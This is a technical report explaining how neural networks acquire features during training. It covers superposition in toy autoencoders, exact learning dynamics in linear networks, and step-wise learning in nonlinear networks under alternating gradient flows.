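# The order in which neural networks acquire features during training

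## Features, limited width and what it means to learn something late

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out close to random, and training adjusts them. The network processes examples, a formula scores its errors, and a small correction to the weights lowers the score. After many corrections, the network responds to properties of its input, such as an edge in an image, the language of a sentence, or the name of a particular person. Researchers call these properties features. Some features appear early in training and others late, often in sudden steps after long stretches in which little seems to happen.

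Theorists have studied how networks change during training, mostly in networks simple enough to solve on paper. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal parts of a network represent, have mostly looked at trained networks and asked how so many features fit into so little space.

### Loss and gradient descent

The loss is the formula that scores the network's errors. A common choice is squared error, the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, averaged over examples. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. For every weight, the training program calculates a slope, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a short distance in whichever direction lowers the loss. Together, these slopes form the gradient. A steeper slope produces a larger move, so how fast a network learns something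 depends on how strongly the loss changes with it.

In practice, each training step uses only a small batch of examples. A property that appears in one example out of a million is missing from nearly every batch, so most steps do nothing to help the network recognize it.

### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its activations, and the length of the list is the layer's width. A list of three numbers marks a point in three-dimensional space, and a list of four thousand marks a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space, where the same geometry applies. A feature is usually taken to be a direction in that space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if one fixed direction represented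 gender.

If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activations are the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The definition of a feature is less settled than this formula suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three definitions and leaned towards a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (one of the individual numbers in a layer). In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network can represent, usually as a direction in its activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list many concepts for which researchers have found a direction, but also exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in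 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A direction need not line up with a single neuron. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the layer has lost no information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a neuron with several unrelated meanings is weak evidence that features share space, which depends on the angles between their directions.

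### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, but data contain far more properties than that. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the vocabularies of language models at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models must represent these and perhaps millions of abstract concepts in layers a few thousand numbers wide. Many of these features are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models can recognize people with only a modest public presence, including several of themselves, whose names presumably make up fewer than one token in a million.

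A network can respond to the shortage by leaving features out or by letting their directions overlap. In high-dimensional spaces, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so allowing small overlaps makes room for many more features. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears to be slightly present too. Superposition can be observed directly in small artificial models. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, though one with considerable evidence.

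### Frequency, importance and target strength

Three properties of a feature affect how strongly training pushes a network to learn it.

A feature's frequency is the probability that it is present in an input. Most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature for him has low frequency. Low-frequency features are also called sparse.

A feature's importance is the weight that the loss gives to errors on it. For example, a program that reads hospital forms might be trained with a loss that weights a missed drug allergy a hundred times more than a missed middle initial. The allergy then has the higher importance, even if far more patients have a middle initial.

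Target strength is how large the correct output for a feature is. In a model that predicts house prices, a swimming pool might add $50,000 and a garden shed $500. Even if pools and sheds are equally common and the loss weights every dollar of error equally, the model has to learn a much larger output for the pool.

Together these make up a feature's signal strength, the size of the training signal it generates. Suppose a network outputs only zeros, and a feature is present with probability p, takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 when present, and has importance I and target strength a. Under squared error, the feature contributes I × p × a² / 3 to the loss. At equal target strength, a feature found in 1 percent of inputs with importance 10 therefore starts with the same share of the loss as one found in 10 percent of inputs with importance 1. The network may still learn the two at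 different speeds, because speed depends on the slopes of the loss, which differ between kinds of network.

The literature uses "importance" in three senses, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a finding. Elhage and colleagues use it, as this report does, for the weight on errors. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, "channel importance" is the coefficient that multiplies the feature in the correct output, which is target strength. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, rank features by frequency and call the frequent ones important.

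### The toy autoencoder

Much of the work on how features share space uses one small model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced. An autoencoder is a network whose task is to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. This one receives a list x of n artificial features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so the experimenter sets its frequency directly. The model works in two steps:

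h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, and compresses the n features into m numbers. Its transpose Wᵀ, the same table of weights with rows and columns exchanged, expands them again. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize squared error weighted by importance:

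L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where x′ᵢ is the model's output for feature i and the sum runs over all features and all examples. The correct output for a feature is its own value, so every feature in this model has the same target strength. Experiments that vary target strength need a different set-up.

The appeal of the model is that its weights are legible. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. Multiplying out the formula gives the output for one feature:

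x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

with j running over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own value times the squared length of its column. If the length is near 1, the value passes through intact and the model represents the feature. If the length is near 0, nothing passes through, and the best the model can do is use the bias to guess the feature's average. The second term is interference. Each other feature leaks in by an amount equal to the dot product of the two columns, which is zero when they are perpendicular.

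ReLU and the bias can remove some of this leakage. ReLU sets negative leaks onto absent features to zero, and a slightly negative bias lets it do the same for small positive leaks, though the bias also shrinks real signals a little.

### Dropped, shared, dedicated

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature. The model may drop it, store it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features, or give it a dedicated direction at right angles to all the rest. Two numbers distinguish these cases: the length of the feature's column, Wᵢ, and the overlap Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and j runs over the other features. If the overlap is 0, no other feature activates that direction. If it is 1 or more, the other features can together activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself does.

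The same paper also defines a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies, as the squared length of its column divided by the sum of that squared length and the overlap. The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers.

| Outcome for the second feature | W | Column length | Overlap | Dimensionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | [1, 0] | 0 | – | 0 |
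| Shared | [1, −1] | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Dedicated | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the shared case, with the bias at zero, the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). An input with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0 is reconstructed exactly. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. Errors occur only when both features are present. If each is present independently in 1 percent of inputs, that happens in one input in 10,000, whereas a model that drops the second feature makes an error in one input in 100.

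Low frequency has two opposing effects. It weakens the signal that would teach the network a feature, but it also reduces the interference from sharing dimensions, because a rare feature is seldom active at the same time as others. Low importance also weakens the signal, since errors on the feature add little to the loss, but the feature still interferes with its neighbours every time it appears.

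In practice, columns rarely have length exactly 0 or 1, so papers need a rule for counting represented features. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented when its column is longer than 1/2. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, instead use the participation ratio (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴, where sᵢ is the length of column i. This needs no cutoff, and it equals k when k columns have equal length and the rest are zero. Neither count guarantees that a feature's value is easy to recover. The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder that can recover every feature to within a stated error.

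### Learning time

A network learns one feature later than another if the first has a later learning time, defined as the point in training at which a feature's error has fallen halfway from its starting value to its final one. If the error begins at 0.03 and settles at 0.01, the learning time is the step at which it passes 0.02. Weighting the error by importance multiplies the starting, halfway and final values by the same factor, so the weighting itself does not shift this point. Importance can change a feature's learning time only by changing how training proceeds.

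The definition measures each feature's progress toward its own final error, which may be high. A shared feature can be learned earlier than a dedicated one and still end up with more error. Even a dropped feature can have a learning time, because the bias can learn its average value, which lowers its error slightly and creates a halfway point. For a feature like those in the toy autoencoder, present in one input out of ten, the best constant prediction removes only 7.5 percent of the error. A learning time is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the improvement.

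### Phase changes and training transitions

The term "phase transition" is used for two different events. One is a jump in the best solution as some property of the data or the model varies. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and map it by varying how sparse and how important features are. To see one, a researcher trains many networks, each with a different setting, and compares them after training, so the resulting map does not show change over time.

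The other, called a training transition here, is a sudden change in the weights and the loss during the training of a single network. It often ends a plateau, a stretch of nearly constant loss that can arise near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction.

Researchers use the term "phase transition" loosely. Guo and colleagues apply it to a change that appears as model width grows, comparing networks after training, even though the fraction of features represented reaches 1 continuously. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses it for an abrupt change between steps 256 and 512 in the training of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) are more careful in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They call sudden drops in the loss during training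 "dynamical transitions" and distinguish them from shifts that occur as the number of training examples or the data distribution varies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a measurable quantity whose change becomes sharper as width, data or compute grows, so a steep curve alone is not enough.

Confusing the two leads to bad inferences. Suppose that rare features end up sharing directions and common ones get dedicated directions, with a sharp boundary at some frequency. That would be a phase change, but it would leave open whether any feature moved from a shared direction to a dedicated one during training, and whether the loss fell in steps or smoothly.

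### Order and fate

A feature's frequency, importance and target strength are the obvious candidates for what determines when a network learns it. The starting weights and training method could also matter, and superposition might change the order by making the learning of one feature depend on others.

The second question is whether the network drops the features it learns last or stores them in superposition. Elhage and colleagues raised a version of this in 2022, asking whether superposition is present from early in training or emerges only later, as a model runs out of room for more features, but they left it for future work. Late features might be dropped or have to share directions because earlier features already occupy the good ones. Alternatively, rarity could both delay the learning of a feature and make sharing the most efficient way to store it. The order of learning would then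 correlate with what happens to a feature without causing it. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that change when a network learns a feature without changing the feature's frequency or importance.

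## Linear networks, where the order can be calculated

A linear network has no ReLU or other nonlinear step, so every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Adding layers does not expand the set of functions the network can represent, because the product of two weight matrices is another matrix, but it does change the course of training. In the simplest cases, a formula gives that course exactly.

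The formulas below treat gradient descent as continuous, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the constant that sets the size of each step). They also assume the features average zero and are uncorrelated, so one feature's weights can usually develop without affecting another's.

### One layer

Take a feature x whose correct output is ax, where a is its target strength, and a network with a single weight s that outputs sx. Let λ be the feature's variance, which here is the average of x². Half the squared error (theorists add the half for convenience) then averages ½λ(a − s)², and gradient descent changes the weight at the rate

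ds/dt = λ(a − s)

If the weight starts at zero, the solution is

s = a(1 − e^(−λt))

The weight moves fastest at the start and slows down as it approaches a. It reaches half its final value at t = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69/λ. With a larger target, the weight has further to go but moves proportionally faster, so target strength doesn't affect when the network learns the feature.

Frequency affects learning time through λ. If a feature is present with probability p and, when present, takes a value spread evenly between −1 and 1, its variance is p/3, so a feature found in 1 percent of inputs takes ten times as long to learn as one found in 10 percent. Giving a feature an importance of I multiplies both its loss and the rate at which it is learned by I. A feature with ten times the importance and a tenth of the frequency of another therefore takes the same time to learn.

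Features with larger λ are learned faster, but the learning overlaps. When a feature with λ = 1 is halfway to its final value, one with λ = 0.5 has gone 29 percent of the way and one with λ = 0.25 has gone 16 percent.

### Two layers

Now let the input pass through a weight u and then a weight v, so that the network outputs uvx. The product s = uv plays the part of the single weight. A small change in u reaches the output only after multiplication by v, so the slope for u is proportional to v, and the slope for v is proportional to u. If the two weights start out equal, the product obeys

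ds/dt = 2s(σ − λs)

where σ = λa is the input-output correlation, the average of the input times the correct output. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the case in which every input has variance 1. The equation is then ds/dt = 2s(σ − s), and its solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a small value s₀ and levels off at σ:

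s = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) e^(−2σt))

It reaches half its final value at

t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1) / (2σ)

*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) extended the solution to inputs of unequal variance. The curve then levels off at σ/λ, which equals a, but how quickly it gets there still depends on σ.

In a two-layer network, the target strength a also affects how fast a feature is learned. With importance included, the feature's growth rate is proportional to I × λ × a, compared with I × λ in one layer. Its share of the initial loss is proportional to I × λ × a². These three measures of signal strength differ only in the power of a. In the house-price model, a pool adds $50,000 and a shed $500. If pools and sheds are equally common, a one-layer network learns both at the same time. A two-layer network takes about 75 times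 as long to learn the shed as the pool if the product of its two weights for each feature starts at a millionth of the shed's target.

### Why only depth gives separate steps

The table compares three features in each kind of network. In the one-layer network their variances are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. In the two-layer network the variances are all 1 and the correlations are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with s₀ = 10⁻⁶.

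| λ or σ | One layer: halfway | One layer: 10% to 90% | Two layers: halfway | Two layers: 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.11 to 2.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.21 to 4.6 | 13.1 | 10.9 to 15.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.77 | 0.42 to 9.2 | 24.9 | 20.5 to 29.3 |

The ratios between the halfway times are similar in the two networks, roughly 1:2:4. But in the one-layer network all three features improve together from the first step, while in the two-layer network each feature finishes most of its growth before the next has visibly begun. When the strongest feature in the two-layer network is halfway to its final value, the second has reached only 0.2 percent of its own.

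These halfway times are for the weights. The error is quadratic, so it halves sooner, at half the listed time in the one-layer network and 0.44/σ earlier in the two-layer network, but the order stays the same.

The difference comes from the factor s in the two-layer equation. While s is tiny, it grows slowly and exponentially, by a constant percentage per unit of time that is higher for stronger correlations. Over a long period, a modest difference in this percentage produces an enormous difference in size. The one-layer equation has no such factor, so learning has no initial delay.

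Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before each rise but don't change how long the rise takes. Reducing s₀ to 10⁻¹² moves the strongest feature's halfway point from 6.9 to 13.8, while its climb from 10 to 90 percent still takes 2.2. This is why small initialization makes the steps so distinct. If s₀ is exactly zero, the network never starts learning, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle point. After learning its first feature, the network is near another saddle point, where the weights for the remaining features are still close to zero. Researchers call this sequence saddle-to-saddle learning, and it also occurs in some nonlinear networks.

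Two layers separate features cleanly only if their strengths are well apart. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed a model with N layers in which a feature of final strength s* obeys

ds/dt = s^(2 − 2/N) (s* − s)

Gissin and colleagues counted two features as learned in sequence if the stronger is nearly finished before the weaker has made much progress. Suppose the strengths are 1.1 and 1, and the stronger must reach 90 percent before the weaker reaches 10 percent. Solving their equation for this case shows that the starting value must be below about 4 × 10⁻²¹ with two layers, but only below about 10⁻⁴ with three. They proved that, in general, as the strengths approach each other, the required starting value shrinks exponentially with two layers but only as a power of the difference with three or more. They concluded that sequential learning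 is possible in shallow models but hard to see in practice.

### From single features to patterns

Real inputs rarely match outputs one-to-one, so the general theory uses modes instead of single features. A mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its strength is the correlation between the two. The singular value decomposition splits any table of input-output correlations into modes, and the singular values are their strengths. Each mode follows its own S-curve if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and if the starting weights line up with the modes.

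Saxe and colleagues checked this on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output properties generated from a branching tree. They trained a linear network from small random weights that were not aligned with the modes, but its learning curves still stayed close to the formula. A nonlinear network trained on the same task behaved similarly, although they expected that agreement to depend on the problem.

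*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a small example in which the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as "can move" and "can fly". The distinction between animals and plants is one mode, and it is stronger than the distinctions between bird and fish or tree and flower because it accounts for more of the data. A two-layer network therefore learns to tell animals from plants first and individual species last. The paper proves that broader distinctions have larger singular values in hierarchical data generated by a branching process, so the order from broad to fine follows from the statistics of the data.

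A rare pattern can also be strong if many properties vary together with it. The same paper considered a category buried in random noise, covering K items and F properties in a dataset of N items and M properties. Whether a network can recover it depends on a single number,

C = SNR × K × F / √(N × M)

where SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) compares how often a property occurs inside the category and outside it. If C is 1 or less, the noise hides the category and the network does not learn it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has C ≈ 1.26 and passes, even though it covers only 4 percent of the items. If those items shared only 20 properties, C would be 0.63 and the category would fail. The frequency of the items alone does not settle the matter.

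Modes also complicate the idea of a learning time, because the error on one property can grow for a while even as the total error shrinks. In the canary example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls. The early modes push it up because they represent the salmon as a typical animal, and the later mode that separates birds from fish brings it back down. This temporary rise never occurs in a one-layer network trained on the same data.

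Gidel and colleagues did not need to assume that inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They needed only the weaker condition that the input correlations and the input-output correlations line up along the same directions. On a scale from 0 (the condition holds perfectly) to 1, they measured a deviation of 0.028 for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), 0.030 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 0.17 for ImageNet (a larger photograph collection). The deviation from the stronger assumption was about 0.7 for all three. They also trained linear autoencoders on artificial data with five underlying components, with variances from 4 down to ¼. The two-layer autoencoder acquired the components in steps, but the one-layer autoencoder did not.

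### The principal-component baseline

So far the networks have had room for everything. To see what happens when they do not, take the toy autoencoder and remove its ReLU and bias. The output is WᵀWx, and every feature has target strength 1. While the columns of W are still short, each grows at a rate that depends only on its own feature:

dWᵢ/dt ≈ 2 Iᵢ λᵢ Wᵢ

The rate is proportional to importance times variance, so a rare but important feature can keep pace with a common, unimportant one.

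Once a column has grown to full length, it affects the others. Suppose all importances are equal and the model has already stored feature 1. The part of W₂ at right angles to W₁ continues to grow at the rate 2λ₂. The part along W₁ now changes at the rate λ₂ − λ₁, which is negative because feature 1 has the larger variance, so that part shrinks. This interference pushes each new feature into the dimensions that are still free. After the model has stored m features, no dimensions are free, and every remaining column shrinks back towards zero, usually after having grown a little.

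The outcome matches that of principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarizes data by the few directions along which they vary most. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the squared error of a two-layer linear autoencoder has a unique minimum, which projects the data onto their first principal components, and that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point. When the features are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, the first components are the features with the largest variances. With five features and a hidden layer of width 2, for example, there are ten possible pairs to store, and by the analysis in Saxe and colleagues, all are unstable except the pair with the two strongest features.

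The saddle points can still slow training a lot. Baldi pointed out that those with lower error are harder to escape, because fewer directions may lead downhill. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved a conjecture from 1989 that in linear networks of any depth, every local minimum is a global minimum. He also showed that deeper networks have some saddle points where the loss does not curve downward in any direction.

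A linear autoencoder provides a baseline for what happens to late features. With m dimensions, it learns the m strongest features, gives each its own direction, and drops the rest. The same ranking determines the order of learning and which features are kept, so the network drops the features that would have been learned last. Letting features share dimensions does not help, because without a ReLU the network cannot filter out the interference between them.

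The match between order and outcome depends on the set-up, and two small changes can break it. The first is combining unequal importance with the autoencoder's tied weights, where the same matrix compresses and expands the input. For example, feature A has importance 10 and variance 0.01, feature B has importance 1 and variance 0.2, and the network has a single dimension to represent them. B has the larger product of importance and variance, 0.2 against 0.1, and is the one learned when both start from equal small weights. But if A is already represented when training begins, B's column shrinks and B is never learned, so the head start determines the outcome. This happens because B is active so often that storing it along the same direction would constantly disturb A's output, where errors are weighted ten times as heavily. Giving the two layers separate weights removes this dependence on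 the head start.

The other change is to let variance and target strength both differ between features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks with such inputs. The mode with the largest input-output correlation starts to grow first, but the best solution of limited width depends on a different matrix, which also involves the input variances. For uncorrelated features with variance λ and target strength a, the two rankings reduce to λa and λa². Suppose feature A has variance 1 and target strength 1, while feature B has variance 0.25 and target strength 3. The correlations are 1 and 0.75, so A comes first. Their shares of the loss are in the ratio 1 to 2.25, so a network with a single hidden dimension reaches a lower loss by storing B. The state that stores A is a saddle point, so training eventually leaves it and replaces A with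 B.

### Thousands of features at once

In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (October 2026), Martin, Bach and Biroli worked out the same dynamics from random starting directions, and then for networks in which the numbers of inputs, hidden dimensions and outputs all grow together. They still assumed uncorrelated inputs with variance 1.

With small starting weights, training has two phases. During the first, the network's internal directions rotate towards the modes of the data while its outputs stay close to zero and the loss hardly changes. The k strongest modes separate from the rest at a rate set by the gap between the strengths σₖ and σₖ₊₁, so modes of similar strength take longer to separate. Learning times based on error miss this phase, and a flat loss curve does not prove that the network has stopped learning about a feature.

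The second phase takes place on a longer timescale, proportional to the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the size of the initialization. In units of that logarithm, a mode of strength σ appears at time 1/(2σ). With ρ = 10⁻⁶ the logarithm is 13.8, so the predicted times for modes of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.25 are 6.9, 13.8 and 27.6. These are close to the 6.9, 13.1 and 24.9 that the exact formula gives with the same starting value. Gidel and colleagues had found 1/σ instead of 1/(2σ), but they measured time in units of the logarithm for a single weight. The logarithm for the product of two weights is twice as large, so the results agree.

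The waiting time is logarithmic in ρ only for two-layer networks. For networks with L > 2 layers, Martin and colleagues estimate a waiting time of order ρ^(−(L − 2)/2). With three layers and ρ = 10⁻⁶, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with 14 for two layers. Their estimate assumes that the directions are already aligned with the data, and how alignment relates to growth in deeper networks remains an open problem.

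A small network has a few well-separated strengths, and its loss falls in distinct steps. As the network grows, the strengths get closer together until they fill a continuous range. At ρ = 10⁻⁶, modes of strength 1 and 0.99 reach their halfway points at times 6.91 and 6.97, but each takes about 2.2 to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so the two rises overlap almost completely. In the limit, the network learns modes in a continuous sequence from strongest to weakest. At time s, in the same logarithmic units, it has learned all the modes stronger than 1/(2s) and none of the weaker ones, which account for all the remaining loss. The loss curve is then smooth even though each mode is still learned along its own S-curve, so a smooth loss curve in a large network is weak evidence against sudden learning of individual features.

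A network whose hidden layer is too narrow to hold every mode learns only the strongest ones. In one set of simulations, Martin and colleagues used 500 inputs, a hidden layer of width 275 and data with 450 modes. The network learned the strongest 275 and dropped the other 175, as the principal-component baseline predicts. When a network has room for every mode, its directions converge exponentially fast, but if the cutoff falls among many modes of similar strength, the network takes much longer to settle on which ones to keep. The remaining misalignment then shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, because the weakest modes that fit are almost as strong as the strongest that do not.

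## Nonlinear networks that learn in steps

In a linear network, the data determine a fixed list of modes, and each mode grows at its own rate. A network with a nonlinear function such as ReLU has no such list, because the inputs a neuron responds to change as its weights change. Training from small weights can still produce long plateaus separated by sudden drops in the loss. Kunin and colleagues describe these drops with a method called alternating gradient flows (AGF), which applies to many kinds of two-layer network and predicts which feature the network learns next, when it learns it, and how far the loss falls.

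### One round of learning

Neuron i in such a network multiplies the input x by its input weights wᵢ, applies a function σ with σ(0) = 0, and multiplies the result by its output weights vᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

The network's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. With small initialization, every neuron starts dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. A neuron becomes active once its weights are large enough to do so.

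The error r(x) is the correct output minus the output of the active neurons. At the start no neuron is active, so the error is the whole correct output. AGF assigns each dormant neuron a utility,

Uᵢ = average over x of fᵢ(x) · r(x)

which is large if the neuron's output tends to match the error. Adding a tiny output fᵢ to the network lowers half the squared error by almost exactly Uᵢ, so gradient descent turns each dormant neuron's weights in the direction that raises its utility. Dormant neurons do not affect one another, since the error depends only on the active ones. The loss barely changes while they turn.

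The neurons also grow as they turn, and eventually one is large enough to affect the output. All the active neurons, including the new one, then adjust together, which produces the sudden drop in loss. When the loss stops falling, the error is smaller, which changes the utility of every neuron that is still dormant, and the next round begins. Dormant neurons keep the direction and size they have reached, so growth in one round counts towards the next.

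A feature's signal strength therefore depends on what the active neurons already explain, and it can fall during training even if the data do not change.

### How long the wait lasts

The length of a plateau depends on how quickly a neuron's output shrinks as its weights shrink. Suppose doubling all of a small neuron's weights multiplies its output by 2^κ. A linear or ReLU neuron multiplies an input weight by an output weight, so κ = 2. If the activation function σ squares its input, the neuron multiplies two input weights by an output weight, so κ = 3.

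Let q be the length of the neuron's list of weights, and let U now stand for the utility it would have at length 1. At length q its utility is U × q^κ. Gradient descent increases q at the rate at which this utility changes with q:

dq/dt = κ U q^(κ−1)

If κ = 2, the right-hand side is 2Uq, so q grows exponentially, as in a two-layer linear network. Starting from a small length α, it reaches 1 at

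t = ln(1/α) / (2U)

If κ = 3, the equation is dq/dt = 3Uq², which means that 1/q falls at the constant rate 3U. It has to fall from 1/α to 1, which takes a time of (1/α − 1)/(3U). For any κ above 2, the same steps give

t = (α^(−(κ−2)) − 1) / (κ(κ − 2)U)

With κU = 1 and α = 0.001, the wait is 6.9 for κ = 2, 999 for κ = 3 and about 500,000 for κ = 4. Reducing α to 0.000001 doubles the wait for κ = 2, but multiplies it by about a thousand for κ = 3 and a million for κ = 4. The effects differ because a neuron with κ = 3 grows at a lower percentage rate when it is smaller. Growing from 0.001 to 0.002 takes half of its wait of 999.

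These formulas treat U as constant, as if the neuron had finished turning at the start. If it is still turning, they give a lower bound on the wait.

### Three features in three rounds

AGF is easiest to follow by hand in a diagonal linear network, where each feature xᵢ has its own pair of weights uᵢ and vᵢ and the output is the sum of the terms uᵢvᵢxᵢ. With uncorrelated features, this is the two-layer linear case from the previous section, but correlations between features make the rounds affect one another.

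Suppose three features have variance 1, features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, and feature 3 is uncorrelated with both. The correct output is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. Let gᵢ be the average of xᵢ times the error, which measures how well feature i matches the remaining error. The best utility available to feature i is |gᵢ|/2, so by the formula for κ = 2, its weights take a time of ln(1/α)/|gᵢ| to reach full size. The table gives times in units of ln(1/α).

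| Round | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | Newly active | Time | Coefficients after re-fitting | Half squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 | Feature 1 | 0.44 | 2.25, 0, 0 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 | Feature 3 | 1.00 | 2.25, 0, 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | Feature 2 | 1.33 | 2, 0.5, 1 | 0 |

Feature 1 has the best match with the error and becomes active first. Re-fitting gives it a coefficient of 2.25 instead of 2 because it is correlated with feature 2 and partly stands in for it. This reduces feature 2's match with the error from 1.5 to 0.375. Feature 3's match stays at 1, so the network learns feature 3 before feature 2, even though feature 2 began with a stronger input-output correlation.

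A feature whose weights grew more in earlier rounds can also become active before one with a higher current match. If the coefficient of x₃ is 0.6 instead of 1, feature 2 becomes active before feature 3, even though its match in the second round is lower (0.375 versus 0.6). By the end of the first round, feature 2's weights have covered 67 percent of the distance from α to 1 on a logarithmic scale, while feature 3's have covered 27 percent. The gradient at a single moment on a plateau is therefore not enough to predict which feature becomes active next.

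### The case with a proof

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that this kind of calculation gives the correct training trajectory for diagonal networks as α approaches zero. Kunin and colleagues then proved that AGF produces the same sequence of plateaus and jump times in that limit. The only condition on the data is that the inputs contain no exact coincidences, which have probability zero if the data come from a continuous distribution. When features are nearly uncorrelated and their target strengths are well separated, the network learns one feature at a time, at about the times the linear theory gives.

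Correlations can make a network unlearn a feature. In an example with two features, Pesme and Flammarion set the correct coefficients to −0.2 and 2. The network first gives feature 1 a coefficient of +0.2, because its correlation with feature 2 means that a positive value lowers the loss. When feature 2 becomes active, feature 1's coefficient drops back to zero, then reaches the correct value of −0.2 in a third step. Gradient descent keeps uᵢ² − vᵢ² constant, so the coefficient uᵢvᵢ can change sign only by passing through the dormant state.

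When many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, the diagonal network converges to the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually leaves many coefficients at exactly zero. The network has a separate pair of weights for every feature, so limited capacity is not why it drops the features with zero coefficients.

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. In Pesme and Flammarion's simulations, the agreement between a finite α and the limit deteriorated quickly after each saddle point, so the theory is least accurate for the features learned last.

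### Waves and attention heads

Kunin and colleagues also applied AGF to modular addition, a standard test task in interpretability. Sums wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a clock with 20 hours, 15 + 8 = 3. They encoded each number by taking a template, which is a list of 20 values, and shifting it by that many places. The network received the shifted templates for two numbers and had to output the template shifted by their sum. Each neuron squared its input, so κ = 3.

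Any such template is a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles over its length. These waves are the Fourier features of the task, and each has a coefficient that gives its size. The highest utility a dormant neuron can reach is proportional to the cube of the coefficient of the largest wave still missing from the output, and neurons reach it by tuning to that wave alone. Halving that coefficient makes a neuron of a given size grow eight times more slowly. After the network has learned a wave, the error has the same form with that wave removed, so dormant neurons then tune to the next-largest wave.

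The experiment used three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5 and a network of 18 neurons. The network learned the waves in that order, and its training closely followed a numerical run of AGF. According to the theory, the three drops account for 76, 19 and 5 percent of the starting loss. The ranking depends on the encoding, however. In the more common version of the task, each number is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the waves in that list all have equal coefficients. The data then provide no ranking, so the order has to come from the starting weights.

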